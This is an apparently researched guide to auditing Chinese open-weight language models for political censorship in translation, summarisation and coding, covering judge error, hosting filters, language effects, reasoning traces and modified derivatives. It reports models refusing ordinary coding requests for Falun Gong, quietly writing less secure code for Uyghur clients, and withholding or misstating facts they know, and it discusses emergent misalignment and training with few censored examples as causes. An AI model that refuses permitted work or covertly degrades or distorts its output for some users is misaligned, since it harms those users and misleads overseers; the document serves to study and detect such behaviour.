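The Tibet comparison probably doesn't have this problem, since the Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot mentions outright refusals only for Falun Gong and the Islamic State. The Islamic State figure probably does, because the reported 42.1 percent can't be a share of 250 programs, which would be a multiple of 0.4 percent. This suggests that CrowdStrike left some requests out. If R1 refused 61 percent of these requests, as it did for the Islamic State overall, only about 98 programs remained. Comparing 42.1 percent of 98 programs with 22.8 percent of 250 would give a p-value of about 0.0003, just below the Bonferroni threshold, instead of about 0.000004 with all 250 programs.

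Refusals can also inflate a general bias score. Abboud and colleagues counted it as unequal treatment if a model refused, or rejected the scenario's premise, for only one of the two countries. Excluding every pair that contained a refusal lowered one Qwen model's score on the conflict and tension pairs from 4.96 to 3.56, so a large part of its apparent bias came from whether it answered rather than how. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored low partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but not very useful.

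### When the judge makes mistakes

An LLM judge can miss real flaws and also report flaws that don't exist. If t is the true share of insecure programs, s the share of insecure programs that the judge catches and f the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags, the measured share is:

m = s × t + f × (1 − t)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample scored by people to estimate s and f, then corrects the measured rate:

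t = (m − f) / (s − f)

CrowdStrike's judge matched the hand scores on 77 of 85 programs, an accuracy of 91 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 95 percent. But accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error the judge made.

CrowdStrike also reports an F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms in one number, of 0.89. If CrowdStrike calculated it in the usual way, the judge correctly identified about 32 insecure programs and 45 secure ones. R1's true baseline rate could be as low as 5 percent if the eight errors were all false alarms, or about 24 percent if they were all missed flaws. The 19 percent figure is therefore a rough guide to how secure R1's code is.

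The gap is less affected, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates for both clients. It would be about 10 points in either case, because equal error rates shrink a gap but can't create one. Unequal error rates can produce a gap where there is no real difference. Suppose 20 percent of programs are insecure for both clients and the judge catches 90 percent of them, but wrongly flags 8 percent of the neutral client's secure programs and 18 percent of the Uyghur client's. The measured rates would be 24.4 and 32.4 percent, an eight-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

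Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that an LLM judge can reverse the ranking of two models. On one set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates increased the false deficit to 33 points.

The auditor should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for each client. Measuring a false-alarm rate of around 10 percent to within 4 percentage points takes about 220 secure programs per client. CrowdStrike's sample had only 85 programs, fewer than one per client description.

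### Hiding the client and the hypothesis

Several studies show that LLM judges react to information that shouldn't matter. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different descriptions of its author or the review task, and the descriptions affected all eight. Some models changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the flaw. The effect was generally stronger for flaws that required an understanding of the program than for those with an obvious pattern. This is worrying because LLM judges are most useful for flaws that require such understanding.

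Comments and variable names can also affect how a model judges code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added comments that misdescribed the task, and GPT-4o's accuracy in judging correct programs fell by up to 26.7 points. Replacing variable names with random letters also changed verdicts. An auditor who removes "Uyghur" from one group's code should therefore make the same kind of replacement in both groups.

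The judge's instructions shouldn't reveal what the auditor expects to find. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that telling judges a particular failure was present influenced them far more than asking them to check for it. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. "Check whether users can read each other's records" is a safer instruction than "This model writes insecure code for dissidents".

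The auditor can check whether hiding the client worked by having the judge score a sample twice, with and without the client's name, and counting the verdicts that change. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a similar measure for labels attached to competing answers. It also records whether the judge's explanation mentions the label, since a label can influence the verdict without appearing there.

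Hiding the trigger from the judge is harder in translation and summarization because the judge has to see the sensitive facts. The auditor can still hide which model wrote the output and, for some texts, replace the names of people and places consistently in both the source and the output.

### Political bias in the judge

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different political leanings, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Positive scores meant an answer leaned left, and negative scores meant it leaned right. On average, the judges gave a clearly left-leaning test answer 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5 instead of zero. They agreed closely, so averaging their scores would not have removed this shared bias.

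The results from Abboud and colleagues are more encouraging. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 as the second. On the conflict and tension pairs, GLM scored the audited models 1.52 to 2.17 points higher on average than Claude did, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically and reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Hiding the countries' names from Claude made little difference. However, each judge saw both answers side by side, which makes unequal treatment easier to notice. A judge that scores one Chinese summary at a time may be more affected by its own political tendencies.

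Using judges from different developers at least shows how much the result depends on the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty in a safety benchmark's average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 percent. In the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. The choice of judge matters most for overall rates, since a judge that is equally strict with every client has much less effect on the gap between clients.

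People fluent in the language should check a random sample of outputs from each group without knowing which model or client produced them. They can also check cases where the judges disagree, but these give a misleading picture of the judges' accuracy. In *Poli-Bias*, Claude's agreement with human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 on randomly chosen pairs but 0.50 once the sample included pairs chosen for disagreement. The sample must also include outputs that the judge passed. If a Tibetan speaker checks 60 translations that the judge marked complete and finds no omissions, up to about 5 percent of such translations could still have one.

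### What others need to check an audit

Abboud and colleagues provide a good example of openness. Alongside their paper, they supplied their prompts, the models' answers, the judges' scores and instructions, the human ratings, and plans for two of the checks that they had finalised before collecting data. A published audit of censorship in non-chat tasks should include:

- the exact model files, software settings and prompts, including the system prompt;
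- the main comparison and the rules for excluding data, with proof that the auditor fixed them before the first run;
- the number of requests, refusals, unusable outputs and scored failures for every task and every trigger tested, including those that showed nothing;
- the outputs themselves, or a sample if some are unsafe to publish;
- the judges' names, versions and instructions, with their missed cases and false alarms for each group in a sample scored by people;
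- the size of each gap with its confidence interval, the number of comparisons, and the method used to account for repeated runs.

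## Separating the weights from the hosting service, the language and the prompt

Suppose an audit finds that a Chinese model omits mentions of detentions when translating news, and does so too often to be chance. Someone who plans to download the model still needs to know whether the weights cause the omissions, or whether the cause might be a filter on the company's servers, a hidden instruction or the language of the request. To find out, the auditor repeats the test, changing one part of the setup at a time.

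### Four places to run the same model

The auditor first runs the published weights on their own machine, where no company can add a filter. They then send the same test items to an independent host (a company that runs other developers' open models for a fee), then to the developer's API, and finally to the developer's app. The figures in this table are invented, and the omission rates cover only completed translations.

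| Where the model runs | Sensitive requests blocked | Omissions, sensitive items | Omissions, control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's machine | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| Independent host | 0% | 15% | 7% |
| Developer's API | 9% | 14% | 6% |
| Developer's app | 9% | 21% | 13% |

The gap between sensitive and control items is 8 points in every setup, so it probably comes from the weights. The blocking first appears at the API, so it comes from the developer's servers. The app leaves out more from sensitive and control items alike, perhaps because of an instruction to give shorter answers, so these extra omissions are unrelated to politics.

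Real results are harder to interpret because the four places differ in more than their filters. A host may run a compressed copy of the weights, for instance. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks which controversial requests models will help with, describes the quality of such hosts as unreliable. Fortune (2025) tried DeepSeek-R1 on a laptop, but the full model doesn't fit on one, so the test used a much smaller model trained on R1's output. A comparison with DeepSeek's website would therefore involve two different models.

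A single setting can also matter more than the choice of host. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2 percent on SpeechMap's test with reasoning on and 62.6 percent with it off. For each run, the auditor should therefore record the exact model version, any compression, the reasoning mode, the randomness setting, the full system prompt, the host and the date.

### What local and hosted runs have shown

Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the clearest example of a model that behaves differently in its developer's app. When Naseh and colleagues ran it locally on their 10,030 prompts, it clearly refused only 13, most of them about the Tiananmen crackdown. They found the same model "significantly stricter" in Alibaba's web app, but give no figure. Someone who tested only the app could easily have blamed the weights for refusals the app caused. The low count of local refusals doesn't show that the weights are neutral, because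 a clear refusal is only one form of censorship.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, provide figures for another model. They ran the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on their own servers and through DeepSeek's API, using sensitive questions and statements about politics, religion, sex and other subjects. The model gave evasive, incomplete or misleading replies 23.2 percent of the time on their servers and 26.8 percent through the API. Outright refusals were slightly more common on their servers, at 4 percent compared with 3.5. (The paper's abstract and conclusion state that the model was more restrictive when run locally, which contradicts the evasion figures in its results.)

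A small average difference can hide a large one on particular subjects. On religion in China, the model refused or evaded about 24 percent of the time when run locally and 41.4 percent through the API. But the researchers randomly selected up to half of the items in each category, so the two versions may have received different items. They also left each version on its default settings, which may differ. A filter is therefore only one possible explanation for the gap.

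### Reading the errors

Error messages give more direct evidence of a filter. In a browser, a block can look just like a refusal by the model. DeepSeek's website showed no warning when it blocked a question, and Doubao presented its stock refusal as an ordinary reply. Ablove and colleagues distinguished the two by recording the data passing between their browser and each service.

When Alibaba's Qwen service blocked a question, it returned HTTP status 400, the standard code for a rejected request, with the label "data-inspection-failed". Another field showed whether the input or the output had triggered the filter. DeepSeek's service returned the success code, 200, but gave "content_filter" as the reason for stopping. A test program that discards failed requests would leave out Qwen's blocks, while one that checks only the status code would count DeepSeek's blocks as answers.

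The recordings sometimes also contained the censored answer. When asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent the browser a reply naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a content warning. The model had answered the question, and a filter had removed the answer.

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five repeats. Output blocks varied between repeats because they depend on what the model writes. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked the output at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five repeats. Tests of an app therefore need repeated runs, just as tests of the weights do.

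Filters can also interfere with scoring. An LLM judge accessed through an API may refuse to process the outputs that matter most. One of SpeechMap's criteria for choosing a new judge was that the judge's API should return no moderation errors.

### Changing only the language

Naseh and colleagues tested R1 in other languages by using GPT-4o to translate all 10,030 English prompts into Chinese, Korean and Farsi. They then used GPT-4.1 to classify whether R1 had censored each answer.

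| Language of the prompt | Censored by R1 |
|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Chinese | 99.57% |
| Korean | 81.34% |
| Farsi | 61.16% |

The English figure is 100 percent because the researchers kept only the prompts that R1 censored in English. This selection can create an apparent language effect where none exists. Suppose a model censors each of 1,000 prompts 70 percent of the time in any language. One English run would select about 700 of them. The model would censor about 490 of those 700 in Chinese, or 70 percent, so Chinese would look less restricted than English. A second English run on the same 700 prompts would also give about 70 percent, but Naseh and colleagues don't report one.

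Comparing the three translated languages is fairer, since the researchers didn't use any of them to select prompts. The gap between Chinese and Farsi is large, at 38 points, and the researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have concentrated on some languages more than others when it trained R1. Poor translations could also have made some of the Farsi prompts less pointed. The results can't show whether R1 is stricter in Chinese than in English, because the set excludes every prompt that R1 answered in English but would have censored in Chinese. Testing that would require an unselected set of prompts, run the same number of times in each language.

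Chinese isn't always the most restricted language. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*, the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security, and the English answer followed the official line more closely than the Chinese and Danish ones. This was only one question, though. Ozerov used hundreds and found that most models' answers were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, so the effect isn't just a difference between English and other languages.

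The choice of model can matter as much as the language. Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, describes a May 2025 SpeechMap comparison in which R1 refused or evaded more questions than Alibaba's Qwen3 in English, Chinese and Finnish alike.

Filters on a hosted service can also differ by language. Ablove and colleagues found that Qwen's input filter blocked largely different questions in English and Chinese. In English it blocked two of their three questions about disputed sovereignty, but Qwen usually answered both in full in Chinese. Someone comparing languages in the app might wrongly conclude that training had made the model more cautious in English. Language comparisons meant to describe the weights therefore have to use a local copy.

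Models also tend to be more evasive in languages they handle less well. Across the 15 models that Lipphardt and colleagues tested, an average of 24.9 percent of answers in Zulu were evasive or incomplete, compared with 14.3 percent in German. Government demands are unlikely to explain this difference. An audit in Tibetan or Uyghur therefore needs harmless control items in the same language, or auditors may mistake a model's general weakness in that language for censorship.

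### Changing only the stated country

The language of a request may affect a model partly because it suggests where the user is. Ozerov tested this idea with system prompts that said the model was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or inside a company with no stated location. A baseline omitted the company description.

Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Mentioning an American company generally reduced the pro-China lean. The version with no location is a valuable control because mentioning any company could make a model more formal or cautious.

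Lipphardt and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen 2.5, an older model, and found that giving a location in the prompt did not significantly change how often it refused or evaded. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can answer just as many questions for both locations but describe the Chinese government more warmly for one of them.

Neither study used translations or summaries, but the method can easily be applied to both. The auditor gives the model the same Chinese article with the same instructions, and changes only the country in the system prompt. If summaries for a company in Shanghai omit the detentions reported in the article more often than summaries for one in Chicago, the stated country is affecting the summaries. The auditor should also repeat the test in English. If the country matters only when the text is in Chinese, testing each factor separately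 could miss the effect.

### Default prompts and agent software

Apps usually add a system prompt that many users never see, and some open-weight models come with a template that inserts a default prompt if the user leaves it blank. "No system prompt" can therefore mean different things in different programs. The safest approach is to save the complete text that reaches the model and compare it across runs.

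A change to such a prompt can have a large effect. xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored unusually badly when SpeechMap first tested it, so xAI changed the system prompt it adds to users' requests. The score rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent with reasoning on, and from 77.9 to 97.9 percent with reasoning off. Grok is an American model and the test covers controversial requests in general, but a system prompt could also change the results of an audit of a Chinese model. A permissive default prompt could hide refusals that reappear when a customer replaces it. A prompt telling the model to avoid controversy could make it leave detentions out of a summary that would otherwise mention them.

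Agent software adds instructions, tools and a different conversation format, and any of these could explain why Chinese models showed less pro-China lean in the coding agents Ozerov tested. To find out which, an auditor can run the model with the agent's system prompt but no tools, then add the tools. If the prompt alone produces the change, the auditor can shorten the prompt step by step to find which instruction causes it.

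The position of a trigger also matters. CrowdStrike named the client in the system prompt, which ordinary users of DeepSeek's app can't edit, so anyone repeating the test in the app would have to name the client in the request itself. If the effect then disappeared, the cause might be the new position rather than the app.

The type of document requested can also change the result. Colville found that Qwen3 tended to follow the official line in formats meant to be factual, such as essays, but fully complied with a request for a speech condemning China's policy in Tibet. An auditor comparing two services should therefore word the request identically for both, down to the choice of "essay" or "speech".

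### What a reasoning trace adds

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Anyone who runs the weights locally can read the whole trace. It can show whether the model identified a sensitive fact before leaving it out, which can't be determined from the final output alone.

In CrowdStrike's tests, R1's traces for the refused Falun Gong requests contained detailed plans for the program, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Some also called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and noted that helping might be against policy, but then returned to the technical work. The final answer was a one-sentence refusal. R1 had evidently understood the task and could do at least part of it, so neither confusion nor lack of ability explains the refusals.

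For direct questions, by contrast, the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1 had empty traces, followed immediately by a slogan or a refusal. An empty trace is therefore a useful warning sign for questions, but an auditor who relied on it when testing code would have missed the refusals that CrowdStrike found. In one of QwQ-32B's 13 refusals, the trace included the dates of the 1989 protests and described the death toll as disputed, but ended with the conclusion that the model couldn't discuss China's internal affairs.

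*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compares traces and answers on a larger scale. Between February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from censored articles. Leaving aside the 12 requests that got an error or a blank reply, they counted how many words from the topic appeared in the trace and in the answer:

relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the trace)

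If the trace contained four of the topic's words and the answer contained two, the score was 50. For 72 of the 646 topics (11.1 percent), the answer contained none of the words, so the score was zero. These answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal, scored zero.

The comparison group of 20 harmless topics is small. Even if harmless topics scored zero as often as sensitive ones, a sample of 20 would contain no zeros about 9 percent of the time. The harmless topics also had nothing to do with China, so they don't show how R1 handles ordinary Chinese subjects. Still, the sensitive topics had lower scores overall, and that difference was statistically significant.

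The researchers then gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. This comparison is less convincing, because V3 has its own writing style and its own censorship. The word "government" appeared less often in R1's answer than in V3's for 77 of the broader topics, and more often for 29. But the imbalance was greater for "analysis", at 65 to 13. There is no obvious political reason to suppress that word, so style may explain much of the difference.

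All the requests went through DeepSeek's API, so the study can't separate the effects of the model's weights from those of the company's filters. Running the same 646 prompts on the downloaded model would help distinguish them.

For summaries, the auditor can mark which facts from the article appear in the trace and which of those reach the summary. Some loss is normal because traces are usually longer than summaries. But if 100 detentions and 100 equally important harmless facts appear in the traces, and the summaries keep 55 of the detentions and 80 of the harmless facts, the model has dropped detentions more often despite having included them in its traces. If the detentions never appear in the traces, the model may have overlooked them, perhaps because the article was long.

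A trace doesn't necessarily show the real cause of an answer, because it is more text from the same model and may omit things that affected the result. In CrowdStrike's examples, the reasoning pointed towards writing the program, but R1 refused anyway. A sentence in the trace describing a group as sensitive may not have caused the refusal either. An auditor who runs the weights locally can test this by removing the sentence, letting the model continue from the edited trace and checking whether it refuses less often.

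### Why one audit isn't enough

A company can change a hosted service at any time, as xAI did with the system prompt for Grok 4 Fast. A similar change may explain why 4 to 5 percent of Tencent's translation rules had stopped working by a second test. Results from an API or an app therefore apply only to the date of the test.

Downloaded weights don't change, but developers often release new ones under a similar name. DeepSeek published R1-0528 in May 2025, four months after the original R1. According to the China Media Project (2025), SpeechMap's data showed that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled model up to then. A company that had audited R1 in January and then installed the update would have relied on results for a more permissive model. The local test is worth repeating whenever the weights, the template or the software changes, and the hosted tests are worth repeating at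 regular intervals.

The repeat audit has to use the same judge, or the scores may change even if the model hasn't. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast as its judge and rescored 569,000 old answers, about 5 percent of the verdicts changed. The average score hardly changed, but one small Microsoft model gained 10.6 points and one of Google's Gemma 3 models lost 8. If the old judge is no longer available, the auditor should have the new one rescore the saved outputs from the earlier audit before comparing the two audits.

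## Tracing the cause and testing modified versions

Running the weights locally can show that the model itself omits mentions of detentions from its translations, but not why. The cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the model or use a version that someone else has fixed. For example, an edit that stops refusals may not remove official phrases that the model learned from state news.

Three causes are plausible, and more than one may apply. Censorship may have shaped the model's training text, the developer may have tuned the model to comply with Chinese rules, or that tuning may have had side effects on unrelated tasks. Each cause would affect non-chat tasks differently.

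| Cause | Expected effect on non-chat tasks | Where else the effect should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Censored training text | Official wording in drafts, captions and labels, especially in Simplified Chinese, but few refusals | The same model before tuning, and models from other countries |
| Tuning to comply with rules | Refusals, stock phrases and missing facts that the model can supply in other circumstances | Models trained on its censored answers, but not the same model before tuning |
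| Side effects of that tuning | Worse work for certain clients, even in tasks that the tuning never covered | Any model with similar tuning, but not the same model before tuning |

An auditor can test some of these predictions on the base model, the version before tuning, if the developer has published it. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, but they will often translate a sentence if the prompt begins with a few example translations. Suppose a base model omits 9 percent of sensitive facts and 8 percent of control facts, while the tuned version, given the same examples, omits 14 percent of sensitive facts and 6 percent of control facts. The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 8, so most of it probably comes from tuning.

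### Censored text in the training data

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. They found content from 325 of the 326 websites they looked for, all of which follow Chinese information controls and which include government sites and state media. Developers can therefore easily end up with such text in their training data, but the search doesn't show how much of it Common Crawl contains.

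Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much Chinese state media text appears in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl. They searched it for long passages that matched 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text just by excluding those sites.

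To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or random CulturaX documents. All three made the model's Chinese answers more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model's answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on random documents answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news rejected the description.

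Ahmed and colleagues looked for the same influence in finished models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each model identical open-ended prompts in Simplified and Traditional characters, then measured how closely the answers resembled censored text, using a classifier that was 91 percent accurate at telling censored from uncensored Chinese text. Every model's answers resembled censored text more closely in Simplified Chinese. For example, ChatGPT's Simplified answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "tense relations" with Han people, while its Traditional answer described mass detention camps.

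These results are unlikely to come from tuning for Chinese regulators, since the companies don't offer the models in mainland China. But both studies measured answers to questions. In a translation or summary, the source text supplies the facts, so censored training text seems more likely to affect the model's wording than to make it omit a detention. The auditor can test this by having an American model summarize the same articles in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. If its Simplified summaries also contain more official terms than its Traditional ones, Chinese tuning isn't needed to explain that difference in a Chinese model's summaries.

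### Information that the model has but withholds

A model that leaves the death toll out of an article about the Tiananmen crackdown may never have learned the figure. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested whether two Qwen3 models could supply facts they normally left out or denied.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, selected 100 that Qwen3-32B answered particularly inaccurately, and used 90 of those for the final test. They extracted more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers to these 90 questions, checked the facts with another model, and counted how many of them Qwen's answers mentioned or contradicted.

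Several techniques made Qwen's answers more truthful, including extra training that encouraged honesty in general, using examples unrelated to the sensitive questions. A model can't learn what happened to Falun Gong members from such examples, so those facts must already have been in the weights. The strongest techniques also worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 and a much larger Qwen model, although none eliminated false answers.

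This is good evidence that tuning can suppress facts, but it doesn't show how many of a model's omissions tuning causes, because the researchers favored questions that Qwen answered truthfully on some runs and falsely on others. Those questions are the most likely to involve withheld information.

Comparing tuned models with their base versions would help show whether tuning causes the censorship. A blog post, *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, reports that the base version of Qwen3.5-9B gave accurate answers about Tiananmen and other subjects that the tuned version censors. This is consistent with tuning being the cause, but the post covers only one small model.

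CEIAS describes a China Media Project investigation in which Qwen3 produced rules for its own answers. The rules for questions about China included "Avoid any negative or critical statements", while those for the United States, Kenya and Belgium called for neutral and objective answers. The model may have invented these rules when asked for them, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a base model.

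A summary may omit a fact for political reasons or because the model overlooked it. The testbed study suggests a way to investigate which happened, since Qwen could identify its own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. In a new conversation, the auditor can give the model its own summary along with the article and ask which important facts are missing. If the model lists the detentions as readily as other missing facts, it probably left them out for some reason other than being unable to recognise their importance.

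### Side effects in unrelated work

CrowdStrike suggests that emergent misalignment may be why R1 would leave the login checks out of a Uyghur website. Uren explains in a Lawfare column that emergent misalignment means training a model to give the desired answers on a narrow subject can make its output worse on many others. Censored training text and withheld facts don't easily explain the missing checks.

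CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. When one of these words appears in the system prompt, the association would make the model behave badly in general, including by writing less secure code. According to Help Net Security, Booz Allen links its results to both training data under Chinese information controls and the methods used to steer models' answers.

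An experiment with an invented group, such as the "Lantern Society", could test CrowdStrike's explanation. Researchers would take a model with no known Chinese political tuning and train one copy to denounce the society or refuse to discuss it, and a second copy on an equal number of neutral answers about it. Both copies would then write programs for the society and for a chess club. If only the first copy wrote less secure code for the society than for the chess club, the political training would be the likely cause. The difference couldn't come from poor code written by the society's members, because the society doesn't exist.

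If emergent misalignment is the cause, R1's other work for the same clients should probably be worse too. If R1 instead writes insecure programs for Uyghur groups but translates and drafts for them as well as for anyone else, a cause specific to code becomes more likely, such as a lack of good programs from the region in the training data.

### What derived models inherit

*Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports that developers had built more than 100,000 models from Qwen by 2025. Many developers start with a model's published weights and train them further. Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

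DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, using about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues tried all six on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Each distilled model refused or gave a slogan on only 15 to 30 prompts (0.15 to 0.30 percent), most of which were about the Tiananmen massacre. In the testbed study, the largest distilled model, based on Llama, also stated falsehoods significantly less often than R1.

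DeepSeek's examples probably contained very little political censorship, since another experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that a model can learn to censor from only a few examples. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, or 95.5 percent. Even ten slogans produced a rate of 82 percent, and ten plain refusals produced 98.5 percent. However, Qwen's earlier tuning may have made it easier to censor than a Llama model would have been.

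The 30 examples barely changed the model's scores on two mathematics tests and a science test, so a company that checked only such benchmarks would probably have missed the censorship. The training also made the model censor more questions on sensitive subjects other than Taiwan, and skip its reasoning more often when answering biology, chemistry and physics questions. This is some evidence that political training has side effects, but skipping the reasoning doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong, and the researchers didn't test code security.

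CrowdStrike's results are harder to reconcile with the low refusal rates. CrowdStrike tested the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters and reports that its findings for R1 largely held for this model too, often with "even more extreme biases". The same model censored only 0.15 percent of prompts in tests by Naseh and colleagues. CrowdStrike gives no figures for the distilled model and doesn't say whether it also refused to write code for Falun Gong.

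If both results are right, a model can lose nearly all of R1's refusals and still write less secure code for the same clients. The distillation examples might have passed on the code effect in some less obvious way, or Llama might already have written worse code for those clients before the distillation. Running the original Llama on the same prompts would test the second explanation. CrowdStrike may already have the data, because it tested an unnamed Western model of the same size, but it published only that model's rate for prompts without triggers.

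Further training of Qwen's weights can leave its restrictions in place. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of 17 decision models that other companies built from Qwen. Each model rated how strongly it would restrict 496 requests about China and 496 comparable requests about other places. On a 0–100 scale, the requests about China averaged 1.3 to 23.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was −0.2 points for an OpenAI model and 5.1 for a Google model.

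Leybovich attributes the gap to Qwen, not to the other companies' data. Qwen is probably a large part of the cause, but the gap varied widely among models built on the same version of Qwen. Models based on Qwen3.8-27B had gaps of 10.1 to 23.1 points, and two based on Qwen3.5-2B had gaps of 1.3 and 11.0. The companies' own training must therefore have reduced the gap in some cases or increased it in others. An auditor has to test each derived model, because knowing which version of Qwen it was built on isn't enough to predict its gap.

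### What removing censorship has changed

Several companies and volunteers publish less censored versions of Chinese models. Some train the model further on new answers, and others edit the weights directly. Most published tests of these versions measure answers to political questions, not translations, labels or code.

Even for questions, fewer refusals don't guarantee better answers. Perplexity, an AI search company, made R1-1776 by training R1 on 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues found no refusals or slogans in its answers to their 10,030 prompts. They then altered the prompts to get the original R1 to answer, and compared the two models' answers. GPT-4.1 rated the original's answers more factual in 58 percent of comparisons, and o3, another OpenAI model, in 62.5 percent.

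In one example, GPT-4.1 found that R1-1776 had wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democracy manifesto. The percentages measure which answers the judges preferred, not how many contained errors. But they suggest that Perplexity's training may have led the model to answer even when it lacked the facts. An invented biography in a briefing note could do more harm than a refusal.

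The size of an improvement also depends heavily on the test. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports results from Interpretic AI, which edited Qwen3.8-27B and tested it in Chinese on the 113 politically sensitive questions from Pan and Xu. An unnamed LLM judge rated 98 (86.7 percent) of the original model's answers as censored, compared with 4 (3.5 percent) of the edited model's. Interpretic doesn't say whether anyone checked the judge's ratings, and it has published no paper or code. The company also warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

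Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes another modified version of the same Qwen model. On 803 prompts drawn from English-language sources, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's account fell from 22 percent in the original model to 0.9 percent in the modified one. The two companies' improvements aren't comparable, because the original model had a problem in 22 percent of answers on this test and 87 percent on the other company's.

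Nous Research also scored how many required facts each answer contained, on a scale of 0 to 5. Official framing nearly disappeared from its modified version's answers, but the fact score rose only from 2.32 to 2.98, so the answers still left out many of the facts. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 scored slightly higher, at 3.10, even though 15 percent of its answers adopted the state's account.

Ko compared two original models with versions that volunteers had edited to suppress refusals. The original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused in 23 of 27 answers about the 1989 crackdown, and the edited version refused in none. The edit changed the model's position on Taiwan much less. Its probability of accepting that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China was still 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. Phrases such as "an inalienable part of China" appeared in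 115 of the edited model's 243 answers, compared with 166 for the original. Someone using the edited model to draft a hotel description might therefore still get a political statement.

Suppressing refusals apparently removed some effects of tuning but left wording and positions that may come partly from training text. The difference between results in Traditional and Simplified Chinese also remained. Adding four sentences about Taiwan's status to the system prompt nearly eliminated that difference and moved the edited Qwen almost completely to Taiwan's position. The prompt stated the facts that the test asked about, so this shows that the model follows such instructions, not that its default position has changed.

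The edit had a different effect on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which already rarely refused. It made the model more likely to answer yes to opposing questions. In Traditional Chinese, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.51 when Ko asked whether Taiwan is a country, and from 0.42 to 0.60 for one question about whether it is part of the People's Republic. In a labelling task, this tendency could lead the edited model to approve or flag many more items of every kind.

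### Hirundo's modified coding model

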